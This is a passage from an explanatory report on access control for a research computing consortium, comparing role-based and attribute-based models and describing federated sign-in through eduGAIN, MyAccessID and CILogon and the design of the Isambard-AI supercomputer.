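A correct rule gives a wrong answer if one of the facts it relies on is wrong. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019) point out in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* that the person gets inappropriate access whether the cause is complacency, error, delay or malice. This is probably the main weakness of attribute-based control. University B would decide on each name itself if it used an access control list, but with attributes it depends on personnel offices, training staff and rule writers at other institutions.

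Small error rates add up when a rule relies on several attributes. Suppose the project record, training date and employer are each right for 99% of the 150 memberships in restricted projects, and the errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.99³, or about 97%, so four or five memberships would have at least one wrong attribute. Some of these errors would wrongly grant access, and those are the least likely to be noticed.

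#### Who asserts a fact

The 2019 guide gives examples of how much confidence to place in a source. Confidence is low for what people report about themselves and for information from a public third party, medium for an authenticated source, and highest for the original source or an authenticated one with a service agreement. By this standard, a training certificate that a researcher uploads is weak evidence, while a date that comes directly from the training office is strong evidence. The guide also suggests storing each attribute's source and the date it was last updated, so that a rule can accept a self-reported value for public data and reject it for the scans.

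#### How fresh it is

Looking up every attribute at its source for every request is slow, so systems keep copies. How long a copy can safely be used depends on what happens when it is out of date. An outdated training date can only cause a wrongful refusal, for instance if the researcher took a new course that morning. An outdated employment record or suspension list can let in someone who should no longer have access. The consortium therefore copies training dates and employment records once a night but checks the suspension register on every request.

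More frequent copying helps little if the source is slow. Suppose two of the 2,000 users leave their employers each day and personnel offices take a week to record it. At any moment, 14 people who have left still count as employed. Nightly copying adds a delay of half a day on average, which raises the number to 15. Copying every minute would remove only that one extra person, so the consortium would do better to ask the personnel offices to record departures sooner.

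In the 2014 guide, Hu and colleagues give the example of a ship with a poor network connection. The ship can store its crew's attributes for a whole deployment because the crew hardly changes. A research system that gains and loses students every term cannot rely on stored attributes for nearly as long.

#### Who can change it

Anyone who can change an attribute can change every decision that depends on it. A person who could add projects to the scans' approved list could give all their members access without touching the dataset rule, as long as they met the other conditions. Both guides say that people must not be able to alter their own clearance, or to alter a resource's attributes to get a request approved. The consortium decides who may change each fact:

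| Fact | Who may change it | Oldest copy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Project membership | The PI proposes and the dataset's owner agrees | None |
| Project approval | The dataset's owner | None |
| Training date | Training office | One day |
| Dataset's tier | The owner or any administrator may raise it; lowering it takes two people from different institutions | None |
| Session's tier | Nobody; the system detects it from the workspace | None |
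| Employer | The partner's personnel office | One day |
| Suspension | Security staff at any partner may suspend; lifting a suspension takes two people | None |

The system logs every change. For resources, the guides also describe software that attaches the attributes to the file with a digital signature, so a later check can detect tampering.

#### What it reveals

Attributes are often personal information. A rule on export controls may depend on a researcher's nationality, and even the dataset rule uses her employer and training record. Hu and colleagues note that access decisions can reveal such facts. If only one person in a project can't read a file, colleagues who know that the rule depends on nationality can guess why. The consortium therefore explains a refusal only to the researcher concerned and restricts who can read the decision log.

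University A could also share less information by sending a simple "yes" to confirm that the student's training is current, instead of the training date. Unlike a date, a stored "yes" gives no sign that the training has since lapsed, so it needs an expiry date. If it expired on the day her training lapsed, anyone could work out when she took the course. A "yes" that expires after one day avoids this, provided that University A's system is available to issue a new one each morning.

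## Choosing between roles and attributes, or combining them

The consortium could protect the hospital scans with either model. The researcher role and the dataset rule normally give the doctoral student the same access, so the models have to be compared on how they handle changes.

### Five events under both models

Nobody seems to have published measured times for the same events under both models. The times below are estimates for the invented consortium and leave out time spent waiting for approvals. The exception is the 17 hours, which is the national laboratory's 220 users multiplied by 4.7 minutes, O'Connor and Loomis's figure for removing one departing employee's permissions in a role-based system.

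| Event | Administrator's work with roles | Administrator's work with attributes |
|---|---|---|
| A student joins project 17 | Check her training and employer, then assign the role: 10 minutes | Record her project membership: 2 minutes |
| A researcher's training lapses | Remove the role and restore it after the course: 10 minutes | None |
| An auditor asks who can read the scans | List the people in about 30 roles: 15 minutes | Run a program that tests the rule: 2 minutes, plus half a day to write it |
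| The laboratory leaves | Remove 220 people from their roles: 17 hours | Remove the laboratory from the data agreements and test the result: 1 hour |
| University A's training database is offline for three days | None | Decide whether to accept older records: 1 hour |

#### A student joins

Under either model, the PI proposes the student and University B has to agree, which may take days. With roles, the administrator then checks the student's training and employer by hand, and may skip the check when busy. With attributes, the system makes that check at every request, and the most likely failure is wrongly refusing access. If University A takes a week to create the student's personnel record, she will have no access to the dataset for that week.

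#### Training lapses

Suppose the training behind a third of the 150 restricted memberships lapses each year. With roles, administrators make 50 removals and 50 restorations, which take about eight hours a year at five minutes each. The delay in removing access is a bigger problem than the work. If staff compare training records with role lists once a week, a lapse goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average, and longer if they miss a week. In a 2015 announcement, NIST made a similar complaint about people who change jobs or leave, because an administrator must change their access by hand, often in several systems.

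With attributes, access ends on the right day without any work.

#### An auditor asks who can read the scans

With roles, an administrator lists the people in the roles that open the scans, which still leaves out anyone with access by another route.

An access review can determine either what a given user can reach or who can reach a given resource. Ferraiolo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Standards*, write that role-based systems handle only the first kind efficiently. Access control lists are efficient for the second, and rules written as logical formulas, as in XACML, are efficient for neither. The auditor's question is therefore the harder of the two for a role-based system, but 30 roles are few enough to search.

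The dataset rule is simple enough to test on every possible case. A session can name only one of its user's own projects, so 3,000 memberships and three tiers give 9,000 cases, which take 90 seconds to test at 10 milliseconds each. The result is valid only for that day's attributes. It would leave out a researcher whose training lapsed yesterday, even though she could regain access by taking a short course. A policy with hundreds of interacting rules would be much harder to review. Kuhn and colleagues warn that an auditor may have to run a large set of rules in exactly the order the system applies them, which can make it impossible to determine what someone in a given job could access.

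Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), another attribute-based standard, makes both kinds of review efficient by storing permissions as connections in a graph. But it does not account for circumstances such as the date, so the consortium would probably need a separate program to enforce the 365-day training limit. Ferraiolo and his co-authors disclosed that he belonged to the NGAC working group.

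#### A partner leaves

If the laboratory leaves, the consortium can block most of its users at once under either model by refusing the laboratory's logins. Staff then have to deal with queued jobs and with people who have a second login from another partner. With roles, an administrator working through 220 names could easily overlook a laboratory employee who signs in through University A.

With attributes, removing the laboratory from the data agreements also ends that employee's access, as long as her record lists both employers. But it may exclude too many people, because the dataset rule requires the agreement to cover all of a researcher's employers. A University A professor with a joint post at the laboratory would lose access to the scans, even if University B wanted her to keep it. Under either model, the consortium also needs new PIs and data stewards for projects that relied on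 laboratory staff.

#### An attribute source is offline or wrong

If University A's training database goes offline, people keep the roles they already have. But the dataset rule requires training records that are at most one day old, so by the second day it denies access to every researcher from University A. The consortium can safely accept older training dates for a while, but not an old copy of the suspension register.

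Wrong data are worse than missing data. Suppose a faulty import puts today's date on every training record at University A. With attributes, everyone whose training has lapsed regains access at once, and nobody is likely to complain. Correcting the database fixes these access decisions as soon as the system copies the new records. With roles, the error spreads only as administrators act on the false dates, but it lasts longer because somebody has to find and undo each mistaken role assignment.

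### Writing roles as attributes

An attribute-based system can reproduce a basic role-based one. Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu, in *A Unified Attribute-Based Access Control Model Covering DAC, MAC and RBAC*, showed in 2012 how to do this by treating roles as attributes whose values are sets. Each user u has the attribute urole(u), the roles she holds. Each session s has srole(s), the roles she has activated, and each resource o has rrole(o), the roles that may read it. The model needs two rules:

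- srole(s) ⊆ urole(u), so a user can activate only her own roles.
- Session s may read resource o if and only if there is a role r in srole(s) such that r ∈ rrole(o).

Another attribute, wrole(o), does the same for writing. With a role hierarchy, a user can also activate roles junior to her own. The reading rule then requires a role r₁ in srole(s) and a role r₂ in rrole(o) such that r₂ ≤ r₁. If rrole(scans) contains project 17's researcher role, the PI can read the scans because her role is senior to the researcher role.

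Jin and colleagues expressed access control lists and Bell-LaPadula-style tiers in the same model, but left separation of duty for later work. Ferraiolo and colleagues point out that XACML's published method for expressing roles also does not demonstrate support for static or dynamic separation of duty. The consortium can still stop people from approving their own exports if it stores the requester's name as an attribute of each outgoing file.

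Attributes are more expressive than roles, because roles can imitate them only with a separate role for each combination of attribute values, but this does not make attributes easier to manage. In *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies*, Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer (2026) call it a misconception that more features make a better model, because features complicate policies and increase the risk of mistakes.

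They give an example of two policies that look different but always reach the same decision. Applied to the scans, it might look like this:

| Policy with "not" | Policy with a deny rule that overrides |
|---|---|
| Permit project members who are not suspended | Permit project members |
| Permit maintainers who are not suspended | Permit maintainers |
| | Deny suspended accounts |

A user may or may not be a member, a maintainer or suspended, which gives eight combinations. Both policies permit the same three, but the left-hand policy is easier to get wrong. Suppose University B adds a rule for visiting auditors. The left-hand policy's author must remember to write "who are not suspended", or a suspended auditor will get in. The right-hand policy's existing deny rule already covers auditors.

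In *More than skin deep*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011) gave 54 participants six tasks and varied how the system resolved conflicts between rules. The method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy in five of the tasks, with differences of up to 78%. The study did not compare roles with attributes, but it suggests that the way a model resolves conflicts can greatly affect how accurately people write its rules.

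### Three combinations

Kuhn and colleagues describe three ways to combine roles and attributes, which differ in whether the role or the attributes have the final word.

With dynamic roles, attributes determine which role a person gets, and the role then supplies the permissions. A program could check the doctoral student's project, training and employer when she signs in and activate the researcher role for project 17 if all are in order. Some systems use attributes alone to determine the role, while others use them only to choose among roles that somebody has already authorised for that user. An organisation can add dynamic roles to an existing role-based system. But if the program checks attributes only at sign-in, a student whose training lapses during a long session keeps the role until the session ends.

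In an attribute-centric design, the role is one attribute among many and carries no permissions of its own. "Role = researcher" is a condition in a rule, like the training date. This is the most flexible combination, but Kuhn and colleagues warn that it quickly loses the administrative simplicity of roles as the number of attributes grows. It can also be as hard to audit as a purely attribute-based system, because a list of researchers does not show what they can open.

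In a role-centric design, roles set the most a person can do and attributes only narrow it. Let P be the permissions of the roles active in a session, and Q the permissions that the attribute rules allow in the circumstances. The session gets

P ∩ Q,

the permissions that are in both sets. The doctoral student's role includes reading the scans, but she can use that permission only while she meets the dataset rule's conditions on training, tier and employers. If she meets all three without having the role, the system refuses her.

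This helps answer the auditor's question because the role lists contain everyone who could read the scans in any circumstances. Attribute rules may block some of those people today, but they can't add anyone. This also limits the damage from a faulty attribute source. The import that put false dates on University A's training records could restore access only to people whose training had lapsed but who still had the role.

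This approach is somewhat less flexible, because a new colleague who meets every condition still has to wait for somebody to assign her a role. That matters little for the restricted tier, since University B wants to approve each person anyway.

#### Counting roles and rules

Kuhn and colleagues argue for putting stable facts, such as a person's position, into roles and leaving changing facts, such as the time of day, to rules. In their example, four of the ten yes-or-no attributes are stable and six change.

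| Design | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Roles only | 2¹⁰ | 1,024 roles |
| Attributes only | 2¹⁰ | 1,024 rules |
| Combined | 2⁴ + 2⁶ | 16 roles and 64 rules |

The arithmetic is correct, but the saving depends on the same rules applying to every role. If each of the 16 roles needed its own set of 64 rules, the total would again be 1,024. The figure for attributes alone is also a worst case. A policy that requires all ten facts to be true needs only one rule, and the consortium's dataset rule covers four conditions.

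Splitting the facts evenly, with five in the roles and five in the rules, would give 32 roles and 32 rules, or 64 items instead of 80. But it would put a changing fact into the roles, so administrators would have to reassign people whenever that fact changed. The consortium should therefore divide facts by how often they change, even if this produces slightly more items.

In the consortium, a person's job and project are the stable facts, so a role-centric design bases its roles on those two. It needs at most 1,200 roles instead of 4,800, and a few shared rules check training, employers, suspensions and the session's tier.

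### Evidence from tests and deployments

The evidence comparing roles with attributes is thin. O'Connor and Loomis's RTI study compared roles with access control lists. *ABAC Lab* (2025), which describes a platform for testing attribute-based policies, reports that the field has no standard benchmarks and few datasets from real organisations. There seems to be no controlled study in which people did the same administrative tasks with roles and with attributes.

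#### Two disputed benchmarks

The analyst firm GigaOm has published two tests that count the policy changes needed to meet a series of data-security requirements. *Immuta vs. Ranger*, by Immuta founder Touw (2021), reports that the first test needed 603 changes with Apache Ranger, which represented the role-based model, and eight with Immuta, which represented the attribute-based model.

The committee that manages Apache Ranger replied in September 2021 that Immuta had sponsored GigaOm's test and that GigaOm had set up Ranger badly. GigaOm counted 101 policy changes for Ranger in a scenario where store managers could see only their own stores' data. The committee said one change would be enough if the policy used a table showing which stores each manager could see.

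The reply gives figures for ten scenarios in which GigaOm had counted changes for both products. Adding them up gives a much smaller gap:

| Ten disputed scenarios | Policy changes |
|---|---|
| Apache Ranger, as GigaOm counted | 499 |
| Apache Ranger, as its committee counted | 21 |
| Immuta, as GigaOm counted | 7 |

Neither side counted all the work, which includes keeping the table of managers and stores up to date and giving each Immuta user the right attributes. The committee showed that Ranger could do the job with few policies, but partly by using something close to attributes, since the policy looks up facts about users in the table.

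The second test, in McKnight and Dolezal's *ABAC vs RBAC*, compared three products. It counted 745 changes for Ranger, 401 for Satori, which combines roles with tags on columns of data, and eight for Immuta. Immuta publicised the result in *GigaOm Report Reveals Advantages of Modern Approach to Data Access Control* (2023). McKnight and Dolezal argued that each product should closely represent its category, but Immuta was the only product they listed in the attribute-based category, so the test cannot separate the merits of the attribute-based model from those of Immuta.

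A smaller example avoids that problem because it uses one product for both models. In *Adventures in attribute-based access control (ABAC)*, Eckman (2023) wrote a Ranger policy that limited users to sales records from their own region and business partner. The policy needed eight conditions with roles and one with attributes. Eckman, an architect at the media company Comcast, also noted that the staff who run an identity provider may be too busy to maintain the extra attributes. Her example shows that using attributes can reduce the number of conditions to write, but it does not measure the total work.

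#### From attributes to roles in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, moved in the opposite direction, from attribute-based to role-based controls. According to Kubernetes (2017), its attribute-based controls were hard to understand and manage. To change a policy, an administrator needed root access to the files on the main server and had to restart a central service. With role-based controls, authorised users could change policies through the system's ordinary interface, without a restart. Later that year, Chiang (2017) reported that the role-based controls had gone from a test version to general release.

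These problems came from how Kubernetes had implemented attributes, so they are weak evidence about attributes in general. But they show that a model's theoretical flexibility is not much use if every change requires a restart.

While translating the old policies into roles, developers also found that many systems gave programs unnecessarily broad access by default, and they narrowed it. Finding such excess permissions may be reason enough to translate rules in either direction.

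During the changeover, administrators could run both models together, but Kubernetes granted a request if either one allowed it, whereas a role-centric design requires both to allow it. A consortium that combines the models should test that requests are denied if they satisfy only the role rules or only the attribute rules.

### The case for each approach

Roles alone make sense when people can judge requests better than rules can. Evolveum, which makes identity-management software, argues that a security officer who knows the organisation can decide most access requests in seconds, calling someone if a request looks suspicious, and that this judgement is almost impossible to automate. Roles also give everyone a common vocabulary, and a researcher can look through a catalogue of roles or ask for the same one as a colleague. They keep working when an outside database fails. Evolveum has a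 commercial interest, but its argument fits a small research group well. The small team that runs the Austrian cluster would probably get little from a policy language that nobody had time to maintain.

The case for roles weakens as more institutions join. Kuhn and colleagues write that roles need either a single administration or definitions that all the organisations share. Someone classed as a "senior researcher" at University A may be classed as a doctoral student at University B. With attributes, each institution can vouch for the facts it knows, such as employment and training, and the resource owner can then write one rule for people it has never met. That makes attributes alone attractive for a large federation with a fast-changing membership. But its members still have to agree on what each attribute means, and NIST describes attribute-based control as easy to set up but complex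 to manage. Rules also multiply as needs change, according to TDWI's *Divide and Control* (2016), although changing a rule can take less work than reassigning people to new roles.

A role-centric combination suits a consortium that has both sensitive data and many short-term members. People decide who belongs to a project, which they do well, and the system checks dates and suspensions because people forget to. The main objection is that staff have to maintain two mechanisms. When a researcher is refused access, the help desk has to find out whether they lack the role or fail a condition. A small team with only public data would gain little from this extra work.

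The consortium uses the role-centric design for its 60 controlled and restricted projects and roles alone for the 240 open ones. All 300 projects can share one set of role templates, and only the 60 depend on the attribute sources.

The table below gives rough guidance for other systems, based more on judgement than measurement. When the rows point to different columns, sensitivity and audit duties should usually come first. Staffing limits how complex the model can realistically be, because an unmaintained model is less safe than a simpler one that staff keep up to date.

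| | Roles alone | Attributes alone | Roles as a limit, narrowed by attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of partners | One to three, with shared role definitions | Many, each with reliable records | Several, with one body that assigns project roles |
| Sensitivity | Mostly public or low-risk resources | Low to moderate, with access based on facts and no need to approve each person | Some resources that could cause severe harm |
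| Rate of change | People change projects, but other conditions rarely change | People and conditions both change daily | Projects last for months, but training, employment or suspensions can change any day |
| Audit duties | Regular lists of who holds each role | Explanations of individual decisions, with tools to test the rules | Lists of everyone who could ever gain access, and explanations of refusals |
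| Staff | Part of one post | A team that can write and test rules, plus staff at each partner to maintain attributes | Administrators for roles and at least one person who can write and test rules |

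## Connecting partner institutions

The institution that can verify a researcher's identity and status is rarely the one that owns the machine or the data she wants to use. For example, University A can confirm that a doctoral student is enrolled, but University B owns the scans she needs, and the scheduler may run her jobs at a national laboratory.

Traditionally, each site creates its own accounts. With two computing sites and a service for the company's model, 2,000 users could need 6,000 accounts, and each site would have to find out separately when somebody changed jobs. In a federation, institutions accept one another's authentication and attributes. In *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication*, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2019) described introducing federation at an MIT supercomputing centre. They wrote that it could eliminate almost all password resets and identity checks, and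 that an account would stop working when its owner left her home institution.

### Signing in through a home institution

Suppose the student signs in to the laboratory's web portal.

1. She chooses University A from a list of institutions.
2. The portal sends her browser to University A's login page with a digitally signed request.
3. University A checks her password and a second proof of identity. The portal never sees the password.
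4. University A sends a signed reply back through her browser, with attributes such as her name, email address and a permanent identifier.
5. The portal checks the signature against University A's public key.
6. The portal looks up what she may do.

The fifth step requires a trustworthy list of keys. National federations such as InCommon in the United States collect their members' keys and web addresses, sign the list and publish it. eduGAIN connects more than 80 of these federations. It includes over 6,000 identity providers and more than 27 million users, according to GÉANT, the organisation of European research networks that runs it.

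A research service may learn very little about a user from a successful login. Prout and colleagues found that many institutions ignored requests for attributes to protect their users' privacy, and confirmed only that a valid but anonymous user had signed in. Federations responded by defining a small standard set of attributes to release to research services. About a third of InCommon's identity providers supported it in 2019, and Prout's team at MIT had to contact the others one at a time. The problem persists in Britain, where many universities release only an opaque identifier or no consistent attributes, according to MyAccessID UK's *FAQ*, based on a workshop in December 2025.

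A login is also a poor reason to grant access. The UK federation's *Attribute-based access control* warns that institutions often give credentials to people who are only indirectly connected to the institution. It advises services to authorise people based on agreed attribute values, since a completed login proves only that two computer systems recognise each other.

### Proxies and the AARC blueprint

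A proxy service saves each site from dealing with thousands of identity providers. MyAccessID, which GÉANT operates, receives the reply from the user's university, checks that the attributes are complete and passes them to the site in a standard form. It also gives each user one permanent identifier across all connected services. MyAccessID UK states that the service only authenticates people, so each computing site still decides what each user may do.

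MyAccessID lets a user link several logins to one account. This would help prevent the researcher with a joint post from requesting an export with one login and approving it with the other. But she has to link the logins herself, so the consortium should also ask new users whether they hold other posts and look for matching names.

A shared proxy centralizes risk as well as work, because an attacker who controlled it could pose as users from all four partners. But the consortium's project lists would again limit the attacker to existing members' permissions.

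The AARC Blueprint Architecture is a widely used plan for arranging such services. *Final Blueprint Architectures version 2025* (Apweiler, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three capabilities. Identity management establishes who someone is, collaboration management records their projects and roles, and service integration connects this information to the machines. One organisation or several can provide these capabilities.

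The blueprint allows two ways to sign in. In the collaboration-first approach, a researcher signs in through her collaboration's own service, which immediately adds her group memberships. In the identity-first approach, she signs in as an individual, and the system fetches her project information only if the service she is using needs it. The consortium uses the identity-first approach because many of its users have several projects and each session must specify one.

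Apweiler and colleagues also recommend releasing as few attributes as possible. Where privacy requires it, a proxy can give each service a different identifier for the same person, so that services cannot combine their records of her activity. The consortium can't do this for export approvals, because separation of duty works only if both sites can recognise the same person.

The blueprint underlies the European Open Science Cloud and the EuroHPC Federation Platform, according to GÉANT's *AARC TREE project concludes ushering new chapter for AAI interoperability* (2026). The EuroHPC platform gives users a single sign-in for several European supercomputers. It opened for new projects in April 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026).

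### How sure a site can be of someone's identity

A second proof of identity at login shows that the person signing in is probably the one who received the account, but not that the institution gave it to the right person. *From Ghost Students to Federal Requirements* (Lewis, 2026) describes attackers who pose as incoming students to obtain a genuine login. Identity proofing means checking who someone is, for example against a passport, and identity assurance is the resulting level of confidence.

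The REFEDS Assurance Framework gives universities a standard way to report how they checked a person's identity, how they tied it to a login and how recently they confirmed the person's affiliation. Few institutions use it. *eID assurance model suitability assessment* (van Dijk, Kuba and colleagues, 2025) calls support "poor", although most employers have checked their researchers' identity documents. Many universities never stored the details of these checks in their databases, so a service that needs them must repeat the check at its own expense.

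National electronic identities are only a partial substitute. Take-up ranges from over 90% of people in the Netherlands to about 22% in Germany, and some countries have no cross-border connection. A government identity also doesn't include a person's employer. According to van Dijk and colleagues, access in high-energy physics usually depends on affiliation, and citizens' identities matter little. In genomics, access usually depends on membership of a project that has signed a legal agreement with data providers, and a person's citizen identity matters at least as much as their affiliation.

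Data owners may require partner institutions to support identity checks. NIH will require verified identities for its controlled-access data by January 2027, according to Lewis. Internet2's *A Roadmap to Be NIH Ready* lists three things a home institution must provide: basic user information, a second proof of identity when NIH asks for one, and identity assurance.

The consortium sets its identity requirements by tier. The open tier requires only a partner login, the controlled tier adds a second proof of identity, and the restricted tier also requires a check of official documents. At 15 minutes each, checking the restricted tier's 150 members would take about 38 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 2,000 users.

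### The arrangement in the United States

CILogon plays a similar role in the United States to MyAccessID in Europe. It accepts logins from InCommon and eduGAIN institutions and turns them into tokens, which are signed digital statements that research software can read. *CILogon Supporting Research Collaborations* (Koranda, 2026) reports that CILogon supports more than 60,000 active users from over 800 organisations. The service began operating in 2010 and has relied on subscriptions from research projects since 2019.

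ACCESS, an NSF programme that gives researchers time on many computing systems, uses CILogon. CILogon's tokens combine attributes from the researcher's home institution with group memberships that the research community records. They can therefore carry some of the information needed for authorisation, whereas MyAccessID leaves that to the sites. InCommon lists the NAIRR pilot among the other services that researchers can reach with their home logins.

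CILogon also accepts accounts from GitHub, Google, Microsoft and ORCID, a registry of researchers. This lets people from organisations outside the federation log in, but a Google account doesn't prove where someone works, so a site that accepts one has to confirm the person's employer another way.

Where a user works can affect access even to ordinary computing time. ACCESS (2025) announced a policy in October that users must not be associated with organisations on several US government lists, and some sites place further limits on international collaborators. A role such as "ACCESS user" therefore depends on attributes that can change during a project.

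### Isambard-AI

The British supercomputer Isambard-AI has one of the best-documented federated access designs. Alam and colleagues built it in less than six months, partly by combining MyAccessID with project roles and short-lived credentials.

#### Authorisation before registration

Isambard-AI requires an invitation before someone can create an account, whereas many systems let people create an account and then request access. An allocator, who awards computing time, creates a project with a fixed allowance and end date and invites its principal investigator. The investigator then signs in through their university and accepts the terms of use. Someone without an invitation may be able to log in through their university but cannot register.

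The PI then invites the researchers. Researchers cannot invite anyone, and the PI can remove them at any time. The identity system has three role levels: researcher, PI and administrator. When the project expires, the system removes everyone on it from the authorisation list.

This order supports least privilege because no account exists without a project that needs it. However, a mistake by the allocator or PI takes effect immediately, since the invitation is the main decision about access.

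#### Accounts and certificates

Each researcher has a separate Unix account for each project. If the doctoral student had two projects there, a program she ran under one account would not automatically have access to the other project's files. The separation resembles a session with one active role, but the operating system enforces it through ordinary file ownership. The consortium would need 3,000 accounts, one per membership, instead of 2,000.

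To connect from a command line, she runs a program called Clifton on her laptop. It sends her public key to a certificate authority called Conch and opens a browser page where she signs in. The portal confirms her access and lists her project accounts. Conch then signs a certificate that contains her key, those accounts and an expiry time. The login server accepts certificates that Conch has signed, so nobody has to install her key on the server or delete it later.

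The certificates last 12 hours, according to *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* by BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine. The attackers who broke into European supercomputers in 2020 used stolen SSH credentials, and a stolen certificate would have worked for at most 12 hours. But one sign-in covers all of a researcher's active projects, so a thief who took her unlocked laptop could reach all of them until the certificate expired.

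An open connection can also outlast its certificate. BriCS therefore forbids sessions that keep running after the user disconnects. Its terms also prohibit attempts to get around the time limit, including by AI agents.

#### Outsiders and administrators

Companies and government bodies are often outside the academic federation, so Isambard-AI gives their staff accounts through an "identity provider of last resort", which the Bristol team manages. A university closes its own logins when people leave, but no employer does this for these accounts, so someone who leaves can keep access until the PI tells the team or the project expires.

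Administrators use a third identity provider and must have a hardware security key. About 20 administrators were expected, all employed by the Bristol centre. A person confirms each administrator's identity before the account becomes active. Administrators reach the management systems through a separate private network, and each service then checks their permissions again, so no administrator has root access everywhere.

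People outside the Isambard team can operate cut-off switches. One blocks SSH connections for a suspect user or, in an extreme case, for everyone. Others close the administrators' network and the route to web notebooks. The people operating the switches can contain an attack at night without waiting for the team, and they do not need access to users' files to do so.

#### Zero trust

Under zero trust, a system evaluates access for each session instead of trusting a request just because it comes from inside its own network. It considers current circumstances, such as the state of the user's identity and device.

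At Isambard-AI, a researcher who has reached the login server has no route to the management network. To use a service there, she would need an administrator's identity, a hardware key and access to the private network, and then permission for that service. When she requests a notebook, the identity service confirms who she is, the portal confirms that her project may use notebooks, and the notebook service verifies the resulting token before starting her session.

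Zero trust doesn't fit supercomputers easily because their designers usually assume a trusted interior where machines exchange data at full speed. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that encryption is still uncommon in high-speed networks and shared file systems, partly because of performance concerns. Isambard-AI therefore applies zero trust most fully at its entrances and between its zones, and less fully among the computers working on a job.

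#### Roles with conditions attached

Alam and colleagues describe the system as role-based, but a role alone is not enough to get in.

| Condition on a researcher's role | How it ends access |
|---|---|
| Affiliation | When her university closes her login, she cannot obtain a new certificate |
| Project | The project reaches its end date, or the PI removes her |
| Time | The certificate expires after 12 hours |
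| Service | The portal refuses a service that her project may not use |

These conditions work like attributes, so the design is close to the consortium's role-centric one. The affiliation condition is the loosest because it tests whether a university login still works, and a university might let a former employee keep their login as a visitor. The consortium's dataset rule directly checks who employs the user.

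Other shared platforms mix the models in similar ways. *AI4EOSC* derives roles from its own groups and from entitlements that trusted identity providers supply. *AI Sandbox* (2026), a plan for a platform that institutions and companies would share, calls its model "role/attribute-based" and combines defined roles with access that expires automatically.

#### Shortcomings and later changes

Alam and colleagues note that the many zones can confuse people and may be hard to scale, and that some of the security tools are new to supercomputing centres and may need extra development. They also note that the federation covers a limited set of institutions and that the provider of last resort has no federation at all. Their main test of notebooks at scale involved 45 trainees at a conference, which showed that the sign-in worked but not how well it would resist an attack.

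Cambridge's Dawn supercomputer has since joined a "thin federation" with Bristol in which each site keeps its autonomy (Alam, 2025). A shared portal opened that July and had about 900 projects and 2,000 users by February 2026, Alam (2026) reported in *AIRRPORT*. Once an allocator approves a project, the portal creates its accounts, storage and permissions in seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. The Bristol and Cambridge teams have also been assessed under Britain's national cyber-security framework, according to MyAccessID UK.

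Access for industry users is still unsettled. MyAccessID UK said in December 2025 that the service could not support users whose organisations had no identity provider. GÉANT's *MyAccessID* advertises options for industry users, and *MyEFP* (Lanzanova, 2026) lists support for them on the EuroHPC platform. The services may differ between countries, so a consortium with a company partner should test the company's login before relying on it.

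Bristol has released Clifton and Conch as open-source software. *Conch-quering Federated Cloud SSH!* (Favaro-Bedford, 2025) describes setting them up on another system and finds that the main obstacle to wider use was translating the user attributes each service expected.

### Who may decide what

Each party in a federation should decide only what it is responsible for and in a position to know.

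| Party | Decides | Does not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Home institution | Who a person is, and whether she still works or studies there | What she may use elsewhere |
| PI | Who is needed on the project | Whether a member may read someone else's data |
| Data owner | Which projects and people may use the data, and for what | Who may use a site's machines for other work |
| Computing site | Who may use its machines, and how securely | Whether the data owner's conditions can be relaxed |

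The new British portal divides the work similarly. The allocator assesses applications, and the computing site controls access to its machines. Under Alam's 2026 plan, the organisation responsible for sensitive third-party data would also approve access and review it periodically, using attributes it receives from the user's identity provider. That part was still in progress in February 2026.

A data owner may want a say in decisions that other parties usually make. NIH (2025) set standard access procedures for its controlled-access repositories, effective that November. Under NIH's guidebook, the person requesting data must be a permanent employee at about the level of a professor or senior researcher, and an official with authority to bind the requester's institution must confirm this. Collaborators at other institutions need their own institution's signature, and approval lasts at most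 12 months.

#### When the parties disagree

Let H, M, D and S stand for the approvals of the home institution, the PI, the data owner and the site. The consortium grants access to data only if

H ∧ M ∧ D ∧ S,

meaning that all four approve. A missing answer counts as a refusal.

When an institution refuses access, the refusal affects only what that institution is responsible for. If University B rejects a new member's request to read the scans, she can still join one of the PI's other projects. If the laboratory bars her from its machines because of her nationality, she can run the same job at University A, provided University B accepts that site. If University A reports that she has left, every permission that depends on her University A login ends.

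This rule puts safety ahead of speed, so a slow or overcautious owner can hold up a project indefinitely. The consortium gives each party ten working days to answer and requires a written reason for a refusal. A PI can appeal to the committee of all four partners, which can demand a better explanation or a new review. The committee cannot grant access to the scans, because University B remains responsible to the patients.

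Suspected attacks need a faster procedure, so an entry in the suspension register takes effect immediately and the parties discuss it afterwards. MyAccessID UK describes a similar process, in which the computing site can block a user immediately and refer the case to the user's home institution.

#### Agreeing on names and meanings

Combining decisions works only if the parties mean the same thing by the same word. A postdoctoral researcher who leads a project might be a "PI" at University B, but NIH does not accept postdocs as requesters of its data. A rule that relied on the title alone would wrongly allow her request.

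Federations reduce this problem with standard attributes. One common attribute combines a person's position with their institution's domain, as in "member@example.edu". The domain lets a site reject statements by University A about University B's staff. Standard definitions for roles within research projects are less settled, and AARC lists its profile for group and role attributes as in progress.

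The consortium's written agreement defines each attribute and specifies its allowed values, its source and a deadline for corrections. For example, "employee" includes people on fixed-term contracts and excludes retired professors who have kept their email addresses. "PI" means a person the consortium has approved to lead a particular project, whatever her title at her home institution.

Some facts need a new attribute. When only one group of users in an organisation has a licence to some content, the UK federation advises giving that group an extra entitlement value and leaving everyone's recorded position unchanged. The consortium could likewise create the value "covered by the scans agreement". Changing a company employee's affiliation to "University A" would also give her access, but it would make every other rule that uses the affiliation unreliable.

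### Permissions that travel between sites

A data owner can also put its access decision in a signed token that the researcher's software presents at another site. These tokens are a modern version of Lampson's capabilities, which are tickets that their holders cannot forge. The International Lattice Data Grid, which shares data from particle-physics simulations, uses them for about 100 registered members. *Status and perspectives of ILDG* (2026) describes how users sign in through eduGAIN and a central service issues tokens that authorise reading or writing at particular storage systems.

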